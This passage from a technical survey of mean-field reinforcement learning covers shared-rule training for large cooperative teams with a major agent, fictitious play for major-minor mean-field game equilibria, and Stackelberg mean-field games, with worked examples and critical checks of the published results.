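In a finite team, each minor agent draws its own action from the rule, so the real distribution differs slightly from the μ′ that the formula predicts. As in the game, this difference vanishes as N grows if the transitions are Lipschitz and all policies satisfy a Lipschitz condition with the same constant. If the minor agents have finitely many states, the difference at any time step is of order 1/√N. For continuous states, the theorem gives no rate.

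As with the bounds for types, the constants are pessimistic. The proof bounds the distance that chance can create in one step by 2|S|/√N, where |S| is the number of minor states. For 25 states and 300 agents that is 2.9, but two distributions can be at most 2 apart on this scale. A sharper calculation gives √(|S|/N), or 0.29. The proof also multiplies the constant by at least 1 + 2L_P for each further step, where L_P is the Lipschitz constant of the minor agents' transitions.

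This growth may explain why the optimality result gives no convergence rate. It shows only that the limit's best policy performs within ε of the finite team's best policy, with ε going to zero as N grows. The proof picks a late time step after which discounting makes all rewards negligible, then takes N large enough to keep the error small in the earlier steps. A longer horizon can require far more agents, as in Motte and Pham's bound.

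The near-optimality result covers the limit's best policy only if that policy satisfies the Lipschitz condition, which the existence theorem doesn't guarantee. For example, if the truck should always drive to the district with more drones, its best action changes abruptly when a district's share of the drones passes one half, so the policy isn't Lipschitz.

The finite team's best policy here means the best one in which all minor agents share a rule and draw their actions independently. A planner with full control could give each drone its own order and split a group of 100 into exactly 50 and 50, while independent coin flips would miss an even split by about five drones. Cui and colleagues consider it plausible that such control brings almost no benefit in large teams, but they do not prove it.

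The results of Motte and Pham and of *Mean-Field Systems with Heterogeneous Subteams* cover parts of this question, but only for teams without a major agent. *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with finite populations directly. Its planner also decides how to split the agents in each state among the actions, and its model tracks the random shocks the agents receive instead of averaging them out.

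### The training loop

The planner's problem has a single decision-maker, so single-agent algorithms can solve it. Cui and colleagues run them on a simulated team with finitely many agents instead of on the limit's equations. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Observe the major agent's state and the current distribution of the minor agents.
2. Let a neural network draw a major action and a decision rule.
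3. Let every minor agent draw its own action from the rule, given its own state.
4. Move all agents and record the team's reward and the new state.
5. After a batch of such steps, update the network as if the major action and the rule had been one agent's action.

The algorithm learns from observed outcomes and doesn't need the transition probabilities. The main version performs step 5 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far one update can change the policy. PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, but its objective gives no incentive to raise an action's probability further once it has risen by 20% in an update.

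With finitely many states and actions, the network outputs one number between −1 and 1 for each pair of state and action. The algorithm adds 1 to each number and rescales the results to sum to 1 within each state, which gives the probability of each action. For example, if the numbers for three actions in a state are 1, 0 and −1, the probabilities are 2/3, 1/3 and almost 0. The network draws its numbers at random around learned values, so the algorithm tests slightly different rules during training.

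A network can't output a separate probability distribution for every point in a continuous state space, so Cui and colleagues divide the space into bins, 49 for a square and 7 for a ring. The network takes a histogram of the minor agents as input and outputs a mean and a standard deviation of the action for each bin. Binning is common in mean-field control. *Convergence of Actor-Critic Learning for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control* (2025), for example, bins the actions as well as the states.

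A rule gives the same instructions to all agents in a bin, even if an agent at one end should go left and an agent at the other end should go right. The square is 4 units wide, so with seven bins per dimension each bin is about 0.57 wide, while in most of the tasks a minor agent moves at most 0.2 or 0.3 per step. The number of bins also grows quickly with the dimension of the space, reaching 343 in three dimensions and 2,401 in four. Cui and colleagues suggest replacing the bins with smooth kernels.

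Binning also violates the theorems' assumption that the rule is Lipschitz in the agent's state, because two agents on either side of a bin's edge can receive very different instructions however close they are. The convergence theorem therefore covers the grid version of the algorithm but not the binned version as implemented.

### Giving credit to a rule

In a large cooperative team, an agent can hardly tell from the shared reward whether its own action was good. Suppose the reward is the share of the team's 300 agents that go right, and each agent goes right with probability 0.5. An agent that goes right adds 0.0033 to the reward, but the other agents' choices make the reward vary with a standard deviation of about 0.029. If an agent compares its average rewards for going right and left after 300 steps, the standard error is still about as large as the 0.0033 difference between them.

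A rule affects every agent at once, so changing the probability of going right from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the expected reward by 0.2, seven times the random variation. Trying each rule once is usually enough to see which is better. This is why Cui and colleagues credit the reward to the rule instead of to individual actions.

The advantage is smaller if all the minor agents train one shared network, as they do in the methods Cui and colleagues compare with theirs. Each step then provides 300 samples instead of one, and their errors partly cancel. In this example, the pooled gradient estimate is about as accurate as the estimate from drawing random rules. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that standard methods can need fewer steps for this reason.

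But drawing rules at random also helps with exploration. Suppose the reward is zero unless more than 60% of the agents go right. If 300 agents each flip a coin, they pass 60% about once in 5,000 steps. If the network instead draws one probability of going right for the whole team, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, they pass it about once in six steps, because the agents shift together.

### What the theory says about training

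Cui and colleagues prove that the policy gradient in the finite team approaches that of the limiting problem as N grows, uniformly over all network parameters. The proof assumes the Lipschitz conditions above and a network whose action probabilities and their gradients are bounded and Lipschitz. Training on a large simulated team therefore updates the network in nearly the same direction as training on the limiting problem would.

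The theorem doesn't show that following this direction leads to the best policy, because gradient methods can stop at a policy that no small change improves, even when a very different one would be better. The theorem also concerns exact gradients, whereas PPO estimates them from samples using a second network and limits each update. In the experiments, a simpler policy gradient method called A2C, which lacks PPO's limit, often got stuck at worse policies.

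There is a stronger result for linear dynamics and quadratic costs without a major agent. Carmona and Laurière consider policies of the form

a = −K(x − x̄) − L x̄,

where x is the agent's state and x̄ is the average state. K determines how an agent reacts to its own distance from the average, and L how it reacts to the average itself. The total cost splits into one part that depends only on K and another that depends only on L. Although neither part has to be convex, the squared gradient is always at least a fixed multiple of the distance to the lowest possible cost. The gradient can therefore vanish only at the optimum, and with small enough steps each update reduces the remaining gap by at least a fixed percentage.

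The result also holds for learning from a simulated team of N agents. The algorithm changes K and L slightly at random, observes the team's cost and moves towards changes that reduced it. With enough samples and agents, it comes within ε of the lowest possible cost with high probability. The proof assumes that the number of agents grows at least like 1/ε, that the initial policies keep the system under control, and that noise reaches every direction of the state space.

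After 800 updates in a one-dimensional test, the cost was about 0.22% above the optimum for teams of 2 and 0.06% above it for teams of 100. It was also 0.06% above the optimum with a simulator that computes the exact average of an infinite team. The best K and L are the same for every team size in this example, so the teams of 2 were learning the same values as the larger teams, but more slowly.

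*Model-free policy gradient for discrete-time mean-field control* (2026) extends policy gradients to more general problems without a major agent. Its algorithm needs only observed trajectories of the system. The paper presents it as the first policy gradient algorithm for discrete-time mean-field control, although Cui and colleagues published one in 2024. There is no comparable proof that training reaches the optimum for a team with a major agent.

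### Five tasks

Cui and colleagues tested their method on five simulated tasks:

- **2G:** The minor agents spread over a square to match two bell-shaped clusters, whose relative sizes swing back and forth every 50 steps. There is no major agent, only a clock.
- **Formation:** A major agent follows a randomly moving target, and the minor agents form a cloud around the major agent.
- **Beach:** The major agent is a bar that moves on a 5 × 5 grid with wrap-around edges and follows a target. The minor agents want to be near the bar but not in a crowd.
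- **Foraging:** Drones collect packages from areas that appear at random and unload them near a truck, which can move only in a strip along one side of the square.
- **Potential:** The minor agents on a ring repel a large object and have to push it towards a moving target. The object is the major agent, but it takes no actions.

Only Formation, Beach and Foraging therefore have a major agent that makes decisions.

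The comparison includes two standard methods, independent PPO (IPPO) and multi-agent PPO (MAPPO). In IPPO, each agent learns from its own experience, and the minor agents share a network. MAPPO adds a central critic, a network that uses information about the whole team to estimate values during training. Both methods use separate policies for major and minor agents, and each minor agent's policy takes that agent's exact state as input, along with the histogram.

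The table shows the average total reward per episode with 20 minor agents. Higher is better. "Shared rule" means the method of Cui and colleagues.

| Task | IPPO | MAPPO | Shared rule, A2C | Shared rule, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2G | −43.9 | −26.0 | −30.6 | **−22.2** |
| Formation | **−51.1** | −101.1 | −79.2 | −63.9 |
| Beach | −350.3 | −342.9 | −424.8 | **−303.5** |
| Foraging | 735.3 | 803.9 | 1398.0 | **1479.4** |
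| Potential | −27.1 | **−26.7** | −50.4 | −31.3 |

The shared rule with PPO does better than the best standard method on 2G, Beach and Foraging and worse on Formation and Potential. In every task, the difference is larger than the 95% confidence intervals. But these intervals only cover variation between test episodes, and the table shows the best policies that training produced. The training curves for the shared rule come from three runs per task (two for Foraging), so we can't tell how often another run would change the ranking.

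All the methods used the same hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), including a learning rate of 0.00005, a discount factor of 0.99 and batches of 24,000 steps. This keeps the comparison simple, but settings that suit one method can handicap another, and Cui and colleagues note that IPPO and MAPPO can be unstable with these. Tuning each method separately could reduce the lead over MAPPO, which is 15% on 2G and 11% on Beach. In Foraging, tuning would have to nearly double MAPPO's score to close the gap.

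The win in Foraging is also surprising because the shared rule apparently doesn't account for how much a drone is carrying. Its 49 bins form a 7 × 7 grid of positions, so a full drone and an empty one in the same place would get the same instructions. Drones under IPPO and MAPPO can see their own load, yet they do much worse. Foraging also violates the Lipschitz condition on transitions, because a drone that comes within 0.5 of the truck unloads completely, while one just outside that range keeps everything.

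Bins may partly explain the loss in Formation, since an agent under IPPO can react to its exact position. They can't fully explain it, because agents under MAPPO can too, and MAPPO did worst.

The reported scores for Beach and Foraging don't match the published reward formulas. In Beach, the best arrangement has 36% of the agents at the bar and 16% on each of the four neighbouring cells. Its reward is −3.05 per step, so no policy could score above −610 in a 200-step episode. The reported score is −303.5, and up to 70% of the trained agents gathered at the bar. In Foraging, new areas contain about 40 units of cargo per episode on average, so under the formula 20 drones could score at most roughly 800, well below the reported 1,479. The experiments seem to have used different scales or weights, which doesn't affect the ranking of methods if they all had the same rewards.

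### Team size and central control

The main training runs used 300 minor agents, so one batch of 24,000 steps contains 7.2 million individual moves but gives the learner only 24,000 samples. Each run took around 24 hours, and all the experiments together used about 300,000 CPU core-hours and no GPUs.

The network's input and output don't depend on N, so a trained policy can run a team of any size. Cui and colleagues tested theirs on teams of 2 to 50 minor agents and compared the results with a team of 500. As the teams grew, their scores approached those of the large team, as the theory predicts. Training directly on 5, 10 or 20 agents gave similar results to training on 300 and transferring the policy. Results on the Potential task were less reliable because they depended on the network's random starting weights.

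A team can also run without a central controller. During training, the network draws one rule for the whole team. Afterwards, each agent can run its own copy of the network and draw its own rule. If the network gives equal chances to "everyone goes left" and "everyone goes right", a single draw keeps the team together, while separate draws send about half the agents each way. In the experiments, separate draws had almost no effect, and they helped slightly in Beach. Shared and separate draws are identical for a deterministic policy, which is enough for optimality in the limit.

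Each agent still has to know the major agent's state and the distribution of all the minor agents. A drone that can see only its neighbours, or a truck that can observe only some of the drones, would have to estimate the distribution.

Later work studies other kinds of team. *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (2025) studies two large competing teams. Its analysis also uses identical policies within a team, with error terms of order 1/√N. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025) covers cooperative agents that communicate over a network. Nobody seems to have independently replicated the five experiments with the shared rule.

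## How is an equilibrium learned when the major agent has its own goal?

If the truck and the drones belong to different companies, no planner can instruct both. Each side maximises its own reward, and a solution is an equilibrium, as in the example of the city and its small firms. Cui and colleagues define this game in *Learning Discrete-Time Major-Minor Mean Field Games* and give an algorithm that searches for equilibria.

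### Two decision problems

Finding an equilibrium requires solving two Markov decision processes at once. In one, a single minor agent tracks its own state s, the major agent's state s⁰ and the mean field μ. In the other, the major agent tracks s⁰ and μ, and must predict how the minor agents will react to its actions.

An equilibrium of the limiting game is an approximate equilibrium of the game with N minor agents, with an error of order 1/√N. Whether the limiting game always has an equilibrium is an open question. The algorithm tries to minimize the exploitability of both the major agent and the minor agents. It looks only for equilibria in which all minor agents use the same policy, although the finite game may have others.

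### Why repeated best responses go in circles

The obvious algorithm computes the best responses of the major agent and the population, adopts both and repeats, but this can fail. For example, every evening, drivers choose road A or road B for the next morning, while an operator decides which road will charge a 1 euro toll. Drivers only want to avoid the toll, and the operator wants as many drivers as possible to pay it. At the only equilibrium, half the drivers take each road and the operator flips a coin to choose the toll road.

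Suppose the drivers and the toll all start on A. The drivers move to B, and the operator moves the toll there too. The drivers then return to A, and the operator moves the toll back to A. After these four moves, the drivers and the toll are back where they started.

In fictitious play, agents respond to the average of all past policies instead of the latest one. *Learning in Mean Field Games: the Fictitious Play* (Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo, 2015) proved that a version of it converges in potential games, where a single function determines all the agents' incentives. Cui and colleagues apply it to the major and minor agents at once. In round n, the newest best response gets weight 1/n in the average, and the old average gets the rest.

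Each pair of numbers in the table gives the share of drivers on A and the probability that the toll is on A. Exploitability is the amount a driver could save plus the amount the operator could gain per driver, in euros. Ties go to A.

| Round | Repeated best response | Exploitability | Fictitious play | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0%, 100% | 1.00 | 0%, 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 0%, 50% | 0.50 |
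| 3 | 100%, 0% | 1.00 | 33%, 33% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 100%, 100% | 1.00 | 50%, 25% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 50%, 70% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 100%, 100% | 1.00 | 47%, 46% | 0.07 |

Repeated best response makes no progress. Fictitious play approaches the equilibrium, but slowly. Going from 10 to 100 rounds only cut exploitability to about a third of its earlier value.

### Averaging distributions and averaging policies

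In longer games, agents pass through many states, and the algorithm can average in more than one way. The exact version averages the distributions that the best responses produce. With a major agent, the crowd's distribution depends on the major agent's past states and actions, so the algorithm must keep a separate average for every such history. If the major agent has two states and two actions, there are over a million histories after ten steps.

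The policy that produces the averaged distribution is a weighted average of the best responses. Suppose there have been two best responses. Under the first, 90% of the agents are at location A and all of them stay. Under the second, 10% are at A and all of them leave. On average, 45% of the agents are at A and stay. To reproduce this, an agent at A has to stay with probability 0.9, because nine out of ten visits to A happen under the first response. A plain average of the two policies gives a probability of only 0.5.

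Cui and colleagues use the exact version for their convergence proof. In their experiments, they use plain averages and let the policies depend on s⁰ and μ instead of the history, so the agents don't have to know the random events that led to the current distribution. They say an earlier fictitious play algorithm for common noise did require this knowledge.

### A grid for the mean field

Because a table can't list every possible mean field, Cui and colleagues divide the space of distributions into cells and let one distribution represent each cell. In all their experiments the minor agents have two states, so μ is a single number between 0 and 1 and the cells are short intervals. (With more states, the number of cells grows very quickly.) Each round then works as follows:

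1. For every cell, major state and major action, compute the next mean field under the minor agents' current average policy, and replace it with the representative of the cell it falls into.
2. Work backwards from the last time step to find the best action for a minor agent in every situation, given the average policies.
3. Do the same for the major agent. Its actions can now lead to different cells, so the calculation includes the crowd's reaction.
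4. Mix both best responses into the averages.

This is ordinary dynamic programming on a finite table, and it requires the exact transition probabilities. In the epidemic experiment described below, which has 120 cells, a minor agent can be in any of 480 situations at each time step, which makes 144,000 over 300 steps.

The algorithm computes a best action for every cell, including cells the population never reaches. This kind of calculation would rule out the odd equilibrium in the city example, where firms add 1/6 of a euro whatever the city does.

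Let δ be an upper limit on the distance between any two distributions in the same cell. Cui and colleagues prove that the exploitability computed on the grid differs from the true exploitability by at most order δ. With two minor states and M cells, δ is about 2/M, or 0.04 for 50 cells and 0.017 for 120.

The proof assumes that policies satisfy a Lipschitz condition, but a policy from the grid can jump at the edge of a cell. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the policies that the algorithm produces. Cui and colleagues leave this gap to future work and rely on simulations instead.

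Rounding errors can also build up over time. Suppose 20% of a population is infected, nobody catches the disease any more, and 2% of the infected recover in each step. The infected share should fall by 0.4 percentage points in the first step. If a grid of 50 cells represents each cell by its midpoint, the share has to move by a full percentage point to reach the next cell. Rounding therefore returns the share to its old value after every step, and it never falls. The grid has to be fine relative to how far the crowd moves in one step, not just relative to the whole range.

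### What the convergence theorem assumes

The convergence theorem concerns an idealised version of fictitious play, in which training runs in continuous time τ instead of separate rounds. The sum of the two exploitabilities then falls at least as fast as 1/τ, so training for twice as long at least halves the bound. The toll table shows that separate rounds can be slower than this. The theorem makes these assumptions:

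- The mean field doesn't affect anyone's transitions. Agents may dislike a crowded place, but the crowd can't block their way or infect them. Cui and colleagues also write that the major agent's action must not affect the minor agents' transitions, although their formula for these transitions still includes it.
- Rewards split into a part that depends on the agent's action and a part that depends on the mean field, so the crowd can't change the price of an action.
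- Minor agents dislike crowds, in the sense of the monotonicity condition for online mirror descent. This has to hold for every state of the major agent.
- During training, the major agent never shifts towards situations that the crowd's learning is making more rewarding.
- If the major agent switched to its own best response, a minor agent would not gain more from its current best response than it does now.

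The last two conditions depend on the path training takes, so they are hard to check in advance. The condition on the major agent is also odd, because a learning agent would normally move towards situations that become more rewarding.

Cui and colleagues give a simple sufficient case for each of these two conditions. The condition on the major agent holds if its reward doesn't depend on the mean field. The condition on the minor agents holds if neither their rewards nor their transitions depend on the major agent. But if both cases apply, the two sides don't interact, and one could solve two separate problems. The theorem also covers a major agent that acts only as common noise, affecting the minor agents but ignoring them, as long as it uses its best policy from the start.

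The theorem doesn't cover the toll game, which violates one of the last two conditions at almost every moment of training. If the operator is moving the toll to A while drivers are still moving there, the operator is shifting towards a road that the crowd is making more rewarding. If drivers have started to leave A, their best response becomes more valuable once the operator always charges on A.

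Even so, exploitability in the idealised toll game falls exactly like 1/τ. The proof requires the drivers' and the operator's exploitabilities to each fall at this rate. They don't, but the operator gains whatever the drivers lose, so the deviations cancel in the sum. The assumptions are therefore stricter than necessary. Some assumption is still needed, because Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle forever in a game with two players and three actions each.

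### Three experiments

Cui and colleagues tested the algorithm on three games. In the epidemic game, people are susceptible or infected, and susceptible people can take precautions that protect them completely but reduce their reward. The major agent is a government that wants few infections and can impose preventive measures. Its state is the season, which switches at random between low and high infectivity. When a tenth of the population is infected, an unprotected person catches the disease with probability 2% per step in the high season, or 1.2% if the government intervenes. In the low season, the probability is 1.2% without intervention and 0.4% with it.

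Cui and colleagues describe the government as able to encourage precautions, but in their formulas intervention discourages individuals from taking them. It makes infection less likely for people who take no precautions, and it raises the penalty for taking precautions from 0.25 to 0.75 per step, the same as the penalty for being ill. If the government always intervenes and the infection rate stays constant, an individual never gains from taking precautions. Intervention in this game is therefore closer to a general restriction that slows the disease for everyone.

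In the buffet game, diners choose between two buffets and prefer full, uncrowded ones. The caterer, the major agent, can refill one buffet at a time. While both buffets have food, diners take an expected 0.20 levels per step, slightly more than the expected 0.18 the caterer can replace. In the advertising game, consumers subscribe to one of two companies, and a regulator tries to prevent a monopoly by influencing how much each company advertises.

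None of the three games meets all the assumptions. Cui and colleagues write that the buffet game violates only the condition on the minor agents' best response, but its food levels also depend on where the diners are. The table checks the conditions that follow directly from the published formulas:

| Condition | Epidemic | Buffet | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crowd affects nobody's transitions | no | no | yes |
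| The major agent's action doesn't affect minor agents' transitions | no | yes | no |
| Rewards split as required | no | yes | no |
| Minor agents don't prefer crowds | yes | yes | no |

The advertising game violates the last condition because consumers earn a reward for having the more popular product.

Cui and colleagues ran the algorithm on grids of 50, 80 and 120 cells. Repeated best response usually ended in a cycle. Fictitious play reduced the exploitability of both the minor agents and the major agent in all three games, most smoothly in the buffet game. When the games had no final step, repeated best response converged for the epidemic game on the 80-cell grid, so its success can depend on the grid. The experiments together used around 20,000 CPU core-hours, about a fifteenth of what the experiments with the shared rule used, but their state spaces were much smaller.

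The policies looked plausible. In the epidemic, people take precautions only while infections are above a threshold. The government intervenes in the low season and relies on people's own caution in the high season. Infections rise towards the end because the game ignores the cost of illness after the last step. Diners move only when the difference between the buffets justifies the cost of moving.

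In the experiments, the agents' total rewards changed little once the grid was fine enough. Cui and colleagues then let finite populations play the policies from the grid of 120, with up to about 200 minor agents in the epidemic and advertising games and a few dozen in the buffet game. As the population grew, average rewards approached the predicted values, with only a small error left. These simulations don't round the population's distribution after each step, so the agreement suggests that rounding errors had little effect on the results.

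The reported exploitabilities are computed on the grid, so they measure how much an agent could gain in the approximate game. The simulations don't show that the policies are nearly an equilibrium for a finite population, because that would require finding a single agent's best response in the finite game and measuring how much it gains.

A game can also have several equilibria, and fictitious play finds only one. Training from three different starting policies gave similar exploitability curves, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out other equilibria. *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games* (Höfer, Soner and Yılmaz, 2025) shows that discrete-time games with finitely many players generally have more than one equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state. The equilibrium becomes unique if the time steps are short enough, because agents can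 then change their state only gradually. This result is not specifically about major agents, but the three games here also approximate continuous processes, with steps of 0.1 to 0.3, so shorter steps might remove some equilibria.

### Several major agents

All the experiments of Cui and colleagues have only one major agent. *Multi-population Mean Field Games with Multiple Major Players* (Dayanıklı and Laurière, 2023) studies a continuous-time game with several populations, each with its own major agent. Each population is the electricity producers of one country, and its major agent is that country's regulator, who sets a carbon tax.

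Each producer decides how much fossil fuel to use. It earns money from its total production, pays a tax proportional to the square of its fuel use, and suffers from pollution at home and in connected countries. It also incurs a penalty if its production differs from the average in connected countries. Each regulator chooses one tax level for the whole period. Its costs include the producers' costs, multiplied by a weight, minus the tax revenue. They also increase if the tax is very high or differs from the taxes in connected countries.

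For given positive taxes, Dayanıklı and Laurière prove that the producers have exactly one equilibrium if the time horizon is short enough. They also derive a formula for the taxes that are best responses to each other, given the producers' fuel use. Their algorithm alternates between solving the producers' equations for the current taxes, which takes an inner loop, and recomputing the taxes. This is repeated best response, the method that cycles in the toll example. They report numerical solutions but don't prove that the outer loop converges.

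In the numerical example, countries 1 and 3 are connected only through country 2. A higher tax in one country reduces production there and, to a lesser extent, in the others. Country 3 reacts more to changes in country 2 than in country 1. When the weight on producers' costs is 1.01, the reported equilibrium taxes for countries 1, 2 and 3 are 24.1, 34.6 and 8.6. If countries 1 and 3 are also connected directly, the taxes are 52.1, 35.3 and 18.4, so the highest tax moves from country 2 to country 1.

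The signs of these taxes don't match the published formula. A regulator in this game takes the producers' fuel use as given when it chooses a tax, just as the city takes its firms' added raises as given. It therefore calculates as if a tax only moved money from producers to the state and couldn't reduce pollution. With a weight of 1.01 on producers' costs, each euro of tax costs the regulator 1.01 euros and brings in 1 euro, so the best tax is negative. The formula gives positive taxes only for weights below 1, and for a given fuel use they rise as the weight falls.

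Dayanıklı and Laurière report the opposite, that regulators who care more about their producers' costs set higher taxes. They attribute this to regulators knowing emissions harm society and setting taxes accordingly. That explanation would fit a regulator who anticipates how producers will respond to a tax, but in a Nash equilibrium with fixed fuel use the regulator doesn't anticipate their response.

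### Neural networks instead of a grid

Cui and colleagues suggest deep reinforcement learning for larger state spaces. Fictitious play is awkward to combine with neural networks because it needs averages. Averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their outputs, and storing every past network takes more and more memory.

*Deciding Bank Interest Rates* (2024) proposes a way around this for a major-minor game with continuous states. It trains deep Q-networks and averages the Q-functions instead of the policies. Each network has a single hidden layer, so its output is a sum over neurons, and the network can be treated mathematically as a distribution over neurons, which is easy to average. For example, combining all the neurons of two networks at half weight gives a network whose output is exactly their average. Unlike the grid algorithm, which relies only on exact calculations,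 the method also includes a learning procedure.

Most recent solvers handle common noise but not a major agent with its own goal. Examples include Wu and colleagues' deep version of online mirror descent and the solver in *Deep Learning and Elicitability for McKean-Vlasov FBSDEs With Common Noise* (2025). One simple way to handle common noise is to simulate a whole crowd for each path of the noise, but this takes a lot of computation. The 2025 solver instead learns the statistics it needs by regression. For example, it estimates the average state of the crowd, given the noise so far, by training a neural network to minimise squared error.

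The same paper describes another 2025 method that encodes the path of the noise with signatures, which are lists of summary numbers computed from the path, and runs a neural solver inside a fictitious play loop. It converges as the number of rounds grows, up to the error of the neural networks. Such solvers could compute the crowd's side of a major-minor game while the major agent's policy stays fixed, but a complete method would also have to update that policy and show that alternating between the two steps converges.

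*Learning Controls in Mean Field Games* (Meynard, 2026) proves that a form of fictitious play converges without monotonicity, even with common noise. Agents average actions taken under the same random shocks, instead of averaging distributions. Unlike the theorem of Cui and colleagues, this result doesn't require rewards to split into separate parts for the action and the crowd. However, the game must be a potential game, and each agent's costs must be convex in its own position and action. The game also has no major agent. To include one in a potential game, the same function would have to determine both the major agent's incentives and the crowd's, which rules out conflicts like the one between the operator and the drivers.

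## What changes when the influential agent commits first?

Neither side moves first in the games of the previous section. But when a road operator publishes its toll for the coming year, drivers can plan around it, and the operator can anticipate their reaction when setting it. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described such games in 1934. One agent, the leader, commits to a policy, and the others, the followers, then settle into an equilibrium among themselves. If the followers are a large population of minor agents, this is a Stackelberg mean-field game.

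### One road, two outcomes

Suppose an operator charges a toll τ between 0 and 1. Crowding slows everyone down, so a trip is worth 1 − x to each driver, where x is the share of drivers on the road. Staying at home is worth 0. Drivers join until a trip is worth exactly the toll, so x = 1 − τ.

If the operator commits first, its revenue is τ(1 − τ), which peaks at τ = 0.5. At that toll, half the drivers use the road and the operator earns 0.25.

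If both sides choose at once, the operator takes the traffic as given. As long as anyone is on the road, a higher toll earns more, so the operator's best response is a toll of 1. But at that toll, the trip is worth taking only if the road is empty. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore τ = 1, with no traffic and no revenue. Drivers break even whether or not the operator commits first, so committing helps the operator without making drivers worse off.

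Let μ*(π⁰) be the followers' equilibrium distribution when the leader's policy is π⁰, and let J⁰(π⁰, μ) be the leader's total reward. A Stackelberg leader maximises J⁰(π⁰, μ*(π⁰)), which accounts for how the followers' distribution changes with the leader's policy. An agent that takes this distribution as given maximises J⁰(π⁰, μ) with μ fixed.

The contrast is weaker if drivers see the toll before they choose. Their policy then responds to any toll, as with the city and its small firms, and an operator that takes this policy as given also charges 0.5. Commitment matters for decisions that the followers can't see yet.

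### Which leaders can commit

Suppose drivers must first decide whether to move to a suburb along the road. The operator promises a toll of 0.5, and half of them move. Once they live there and have to commute, the operator can double its revenue by raising the toll to 1. Drivers who expect this won't believe the promise, so they don't move and the road is empty again.

So the model fits leaders that cannot easily break their commitments. A tax authority whose rates are law comes close, as do a platform with published commissions and the utility in *Learning in Stackelberg Markov Games* (He, Liu and Chen), which sets electricity rates for a large population of households. *Transition-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Stackelberg Mean-Field Games* gives fleet management and ad auctions as examples, and *Deep Learning for Stackelberg Mean Field Games via Single-Level Reformulation*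 (Laurière, 2024) adds bank regulators, employers who write contracts for many employees, and carbon taxes.

The assumption that the influential agent commits first fits less well when a government can change its epidemic rules every week, or when a carbon tax may not survive the next election. A large investor selling off assets usually cannot commit to a selling schedule and has good reasons to hide it, although *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (Zeng, Evans and colleagues, 2025) calls this case a prominent example of such games.

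Bensoussan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On Convergence Rates of General N-Player Stackelberg Games*, argue that models with simultaneous moves have limited use in economics because most governments have some authority to steer a community. That is a fair point, but a government that can set a rule may not be able to stick to it.

A leader may want to abandon a plan that was optimal when it was made. In an example from *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026), a leader and a follower start at 0 and move along a line for six minutes, each at a speed between 0 and 1. The leader wants to end up close to the follower, and the follower wants to end up far away. The leader's loss is the squared distance between them at the end. Its best commitment is to move at half speed, so it ends at 3, the follower ends at 0 or 6, and the loss is 9. But suppose the follower has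 stood still for the first four minutes. The leader is now at 2, and if it could choose again, it would stop there, which would limit its loss to 4.

*Linear Quadratic Mean Field Stackelberg Games* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares two forms of commitment when the followers cooperate to minimise their total cost. The leader announces either an open-loop plan or a closed-loop (feedback) rule that reacts to current states. In the paper's numerical comparison, the open-loop plan is generally better for the leader and the feedback rule is better for the followers.

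### Two parts of a gradient

A leader that learns by gradient steps needs to know how its reward changes with its policy. In the toll game, the revenue is τx, and its derivative has two parts:

d(revenue)/dτ = x + τ × dx/dτ.

The x is the extra income from drivers who stay, and the other term is the loss from drivers who leave. Since dx/dτ is −1, the total is 1 − 2τ. An operator that simply observes the traffic and asks whether a higher toll would earn more sees only the x. The table starts both kinds of operator at a toll of 0.2, with a step size of 0.1, and lets the traffic adjust fully after each step:

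| Steps | Toll, full gradient | Revenue | Toll, traffic taken as given | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The second operator does well at first but then causes everyone to leave. Letting the drivers adapt faster wouldn't help, because they already adapt fully between steps.

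The leader can get the missing term by re-solving the followers' game for slightly different tolls and comparing the revenues, but each comparison requires computing a full equilibrium. The leader can also differentiate the equilibrium condition. Here the condition 1 − x = τ gives dx/dτ = −1 directly, but in a dynamic game the condition is a large system of equations.

Another approach, used in Laurière's 2024 work with Gökçe Dayanıklı, turns the two levels into one problem. A planner chooses the leader's policy and the followers' behaviour together, but is penalized when the followers' behaviour is not an equilibrium. Without a penalty, a planner in the toll game would send every driver onto the road at a toll of 1. With a penalty of λ times the drivers' exploitability, its best choice is τ = x = 0.5 for any λ above 1. Zeng and colleagues point out that the method has no learning algorithm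 with a convergence proof. Laurière knows of very few numerical methods for any kind of Stackelberg mean-field game.

### An algorithm with a convergence rate

Zeng and colleagues propose AC-SMFG, which avoids solving the followers' game in an inner loop. The leader and one representative follower each have a policy and an estimated value function, and the algorithm keeps an estimate of the mean field. Each iteration goes as follows:

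1. Draw one step from each of two simulated paths. The first path restarts with probability 1 − γ, and the second runs on without restarts.
2. Use the first path to adjust both policies. Each side makes its action more likely if the reward plus the discounted value of the next state beat its estimate.
3. Move the mean-field estimate a little towards the state on the second path.
4. Correct both value estimates.

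All step sizes shrink like 1/√k, where k is the number of iterations. The leader's steps are the smallest and those for the value estimates are the largest, so the crowd can keep up with the leader.

Zeng and colleagues prove that the expected squared gradient of the leader's objective, at the best of the first k iterations, falls as 1/√k up to logarithmic factors. Halving it takes about four times as many iterations. They know of no earlier Stackelberg mean-field algorithm with such a rate. A comparable algorithm for general two-level problems had a rate of k^(−2/5), so halving took about 5.7 times as many iterations, and it needed stronger assumptions about the lower level. The proof shows only that the gradient approaches zero, which can happen at a policy that isn't the leader's best.

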